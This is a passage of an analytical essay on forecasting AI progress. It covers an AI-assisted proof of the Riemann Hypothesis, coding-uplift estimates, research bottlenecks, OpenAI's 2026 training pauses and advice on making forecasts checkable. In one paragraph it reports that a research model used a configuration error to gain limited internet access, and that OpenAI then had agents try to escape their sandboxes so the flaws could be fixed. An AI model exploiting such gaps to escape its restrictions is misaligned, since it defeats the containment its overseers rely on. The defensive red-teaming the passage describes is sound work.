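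Claude's share of the discovery is less certain than the proof. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says that the work took about six weeks, with Alpöge steering the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" in a note quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and he admits that he does not yet understand all of the proof. This makes his account more believable, since he could hardly have supplied arguments he cannot follow. But he works for Anthropic, which sells Claude and was about to offer its shares to the public, and nobody outside the company has measured the two contributions.

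The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, came much earlier than most experts expected. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or help substantially, by 2040. At a constant rate, that is about 6 per cent a year. The past record of conjectures would give a similar figure. Six of the seven problems were still open, and if each had a 1 per cent chance of being proved every year, there would be a 60 per cent chance of at least one proof in 15 years. So the median expert was forecasting roughly what mathematicians might have achieved at their old pace, with AI helping in every case. The first proof came after about a year. One early success is weak evidence about a rate, but it favours forecasters who thought AI would raise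 it.

A conjecture is an unusually convenient target for AI because a computer can check the answer. New ideas in AI research have no such check, and testing one at full scale can take weeks of expensive computing. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) describes a harder test of originality that Hassabis has suggested, in which developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. Compared with the Riemann proof, success would be much better evidence that AI can supply the kind of insight a forecaster cannot list, because nobody in 1911 could have specified that theory as a target.

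For AI research itself, the companies' own figures are much higher than independent ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made their coding four times as fast, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. A METR study measured a gain of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Lifland and colleagues, who report both figures, suspect that the employees overestimate. Epoch AI (2026) also found signs of a speed-up in its study of one software project, but says that its results fall short of causal evidence, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken without AI. Kokotajlo's simple model shows how much the starting figure matters:

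| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's employees | September 2027 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | Top of the range METR measured | May 2029 |

The doubling time matters more than the starting figure, which moves the date by less than two years. If the doubling time is ten months instead of five, an uplift of 2 doesn't reach 20 until early 2030. The best evidence for a short doubling time is the rise in Anthropic employees' own estimates, so the trend could look steeper than it is if they have grown more enthusiastic about AI.

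Making coding much faster may speed up research far less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 20 times as fast, while the other half of the work takes as long as before, research becomes only 1.9 times as fast overall. More copies of an AI researcher would not remove this limit if the other half is spent waiting for experiments on a fixed number of chips.

Copies also have less variety than people. Suppose a thousand copies of a model look for an idea, each with a discovery rate of 0.001 a year. If they search independently, the total rate is 1 a year, and the chance of finding the idea within five years is over 99 per cent. Now suppose there is an even chance that the model cannot think of the idea at all, and that otherwise each copy has a rate of 0.002 a year. The average rate is the same, but the chance of success within five years is only 50 per cent, and another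 thousand copies would hardly change it. The pioneers of neural networks in the 1960s had a similar problem when they all chose units that jump between two values. A company that bought more copies might still have to wait for a different model or a person who thinks differently.

So AI systems that do research probably weaken Mill's argument most for problems with a clear target and an easy test. For these problems, a forecaster can increasingly treat the number of able searchers as something money can buy. But someone still has to choose the problem. In this case Alpöge chose it and had unusual access to the model, and the date of the proof may have depended on both.

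### Decisions by a few people

Only a few companies lead AI development, so their managers' decisions are special causes in Mill's sense. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons. One was a July security incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The other was early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules.

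OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

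Eleven days hardly matter to a forecast measured in years. Epoch AI's index has recently risen by about 15 points a year, or less than half a point in eleven days, and OpenAI's rivals were free to carry on. Even a much longer pause by one company would mainly make that company fall behind its rivals, since the typical leading model has held the top score for only about seven weeks. A decision that covered every company would matter more. Muehlhauser had already listed an unwillingness to proceed, for example because of widely held safety concerns, among the events that could upset AI forecasts.

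Some forecasters now want governments to make such a decision. In July 2026 six researchers, including Kokotajlo, published a plan to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries. The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China. Kokotajlo can expect AI research to be fully automated by the end of 2028 and still propose a date in the 2040s for what might follow, because the first is a forecast of what is technically possible and the second is a choice. If governments adopted the plan, it would move the date by more than most disagreements about missing ideas do.

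The AI Futures Project used to leave unclear whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. In August, Lifland and colleagues admitted that they had not thought much about this, and that some of them had assumed the opposite of what their published notes implied. They now forecast only what will happen if nobody slows AI down. This makes their technical judgement easier to test, but anyone who wants to know when AGI will arrive also has to account for the chance of a slowdown. In the invented example, a one-in-five chance that governments halt the work for the whole five years would cut the chance of success from 57 to 46 per cent.

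If five years pass without success because governments halted the work, the failure is almost no evidence about whether an insight was missing. A forecaster who had not recorded the halt might raise her probability that an insight was missing to 72 per cent, when she should have left it near 40.

### Making a forecast that others can check

A forecaster should first say what would count as success. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027" and did not define the term. The report grades its own predictions, and it counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that nobody will know how to score this one. Small changes in wording can also change forecasts greatly. When AI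 Impacts asked researchers about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately about machines that could do every occupation, the median dates were more than sixty years apart.

The Riemann Hypothesis shows that even a precise target can have several dates. Lean's checkers accepted the proof in November 2026, but the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its Millennium Prize only after a proof has been published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. A forecast of when AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem could therefore be right in 2026 or still open in 2028, depending on which event the forecaster meant.

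The forecaster next lists the prerequisites, giving each a probability and a reason why the target requires it. Hassabis's three unsolved problems would be a reasonable start for AGI. Some items will be false prerequisites, like the disputed one in the forecast for 2043, so the forecaster should check whether people or existing systems manage without each one. The list should also include an entry for something nobody has thought of. The probability for this entry can only be a rough judgement, but leaving the entry out amounts to setting that probability at zero.

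Forecasters should give separate numbers for the trend and the insight, as in the invented example: the chance that known methods suffice, how long the remaining work would take, and the average wait for an insight if they don't. They should also separately estimate the chance that somebody stops the work. Readers who disagree with the final date can then see which number they dispute. Most of the forecasts Muehlhauser read in 2016 didn't make this possible, and many forecasts still don't.

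Forecasters should state what evidence would change their forecast, and by how much. On Kokotajlo's figures, uplift should reach about 5 by June 2027. If a careful study found an uplift of only 2.5 then, the part of uplift above 1 would have been doubling every 17 months instead of every five. The same simple model would then predict the automated coder in 2032 instead of 2028.
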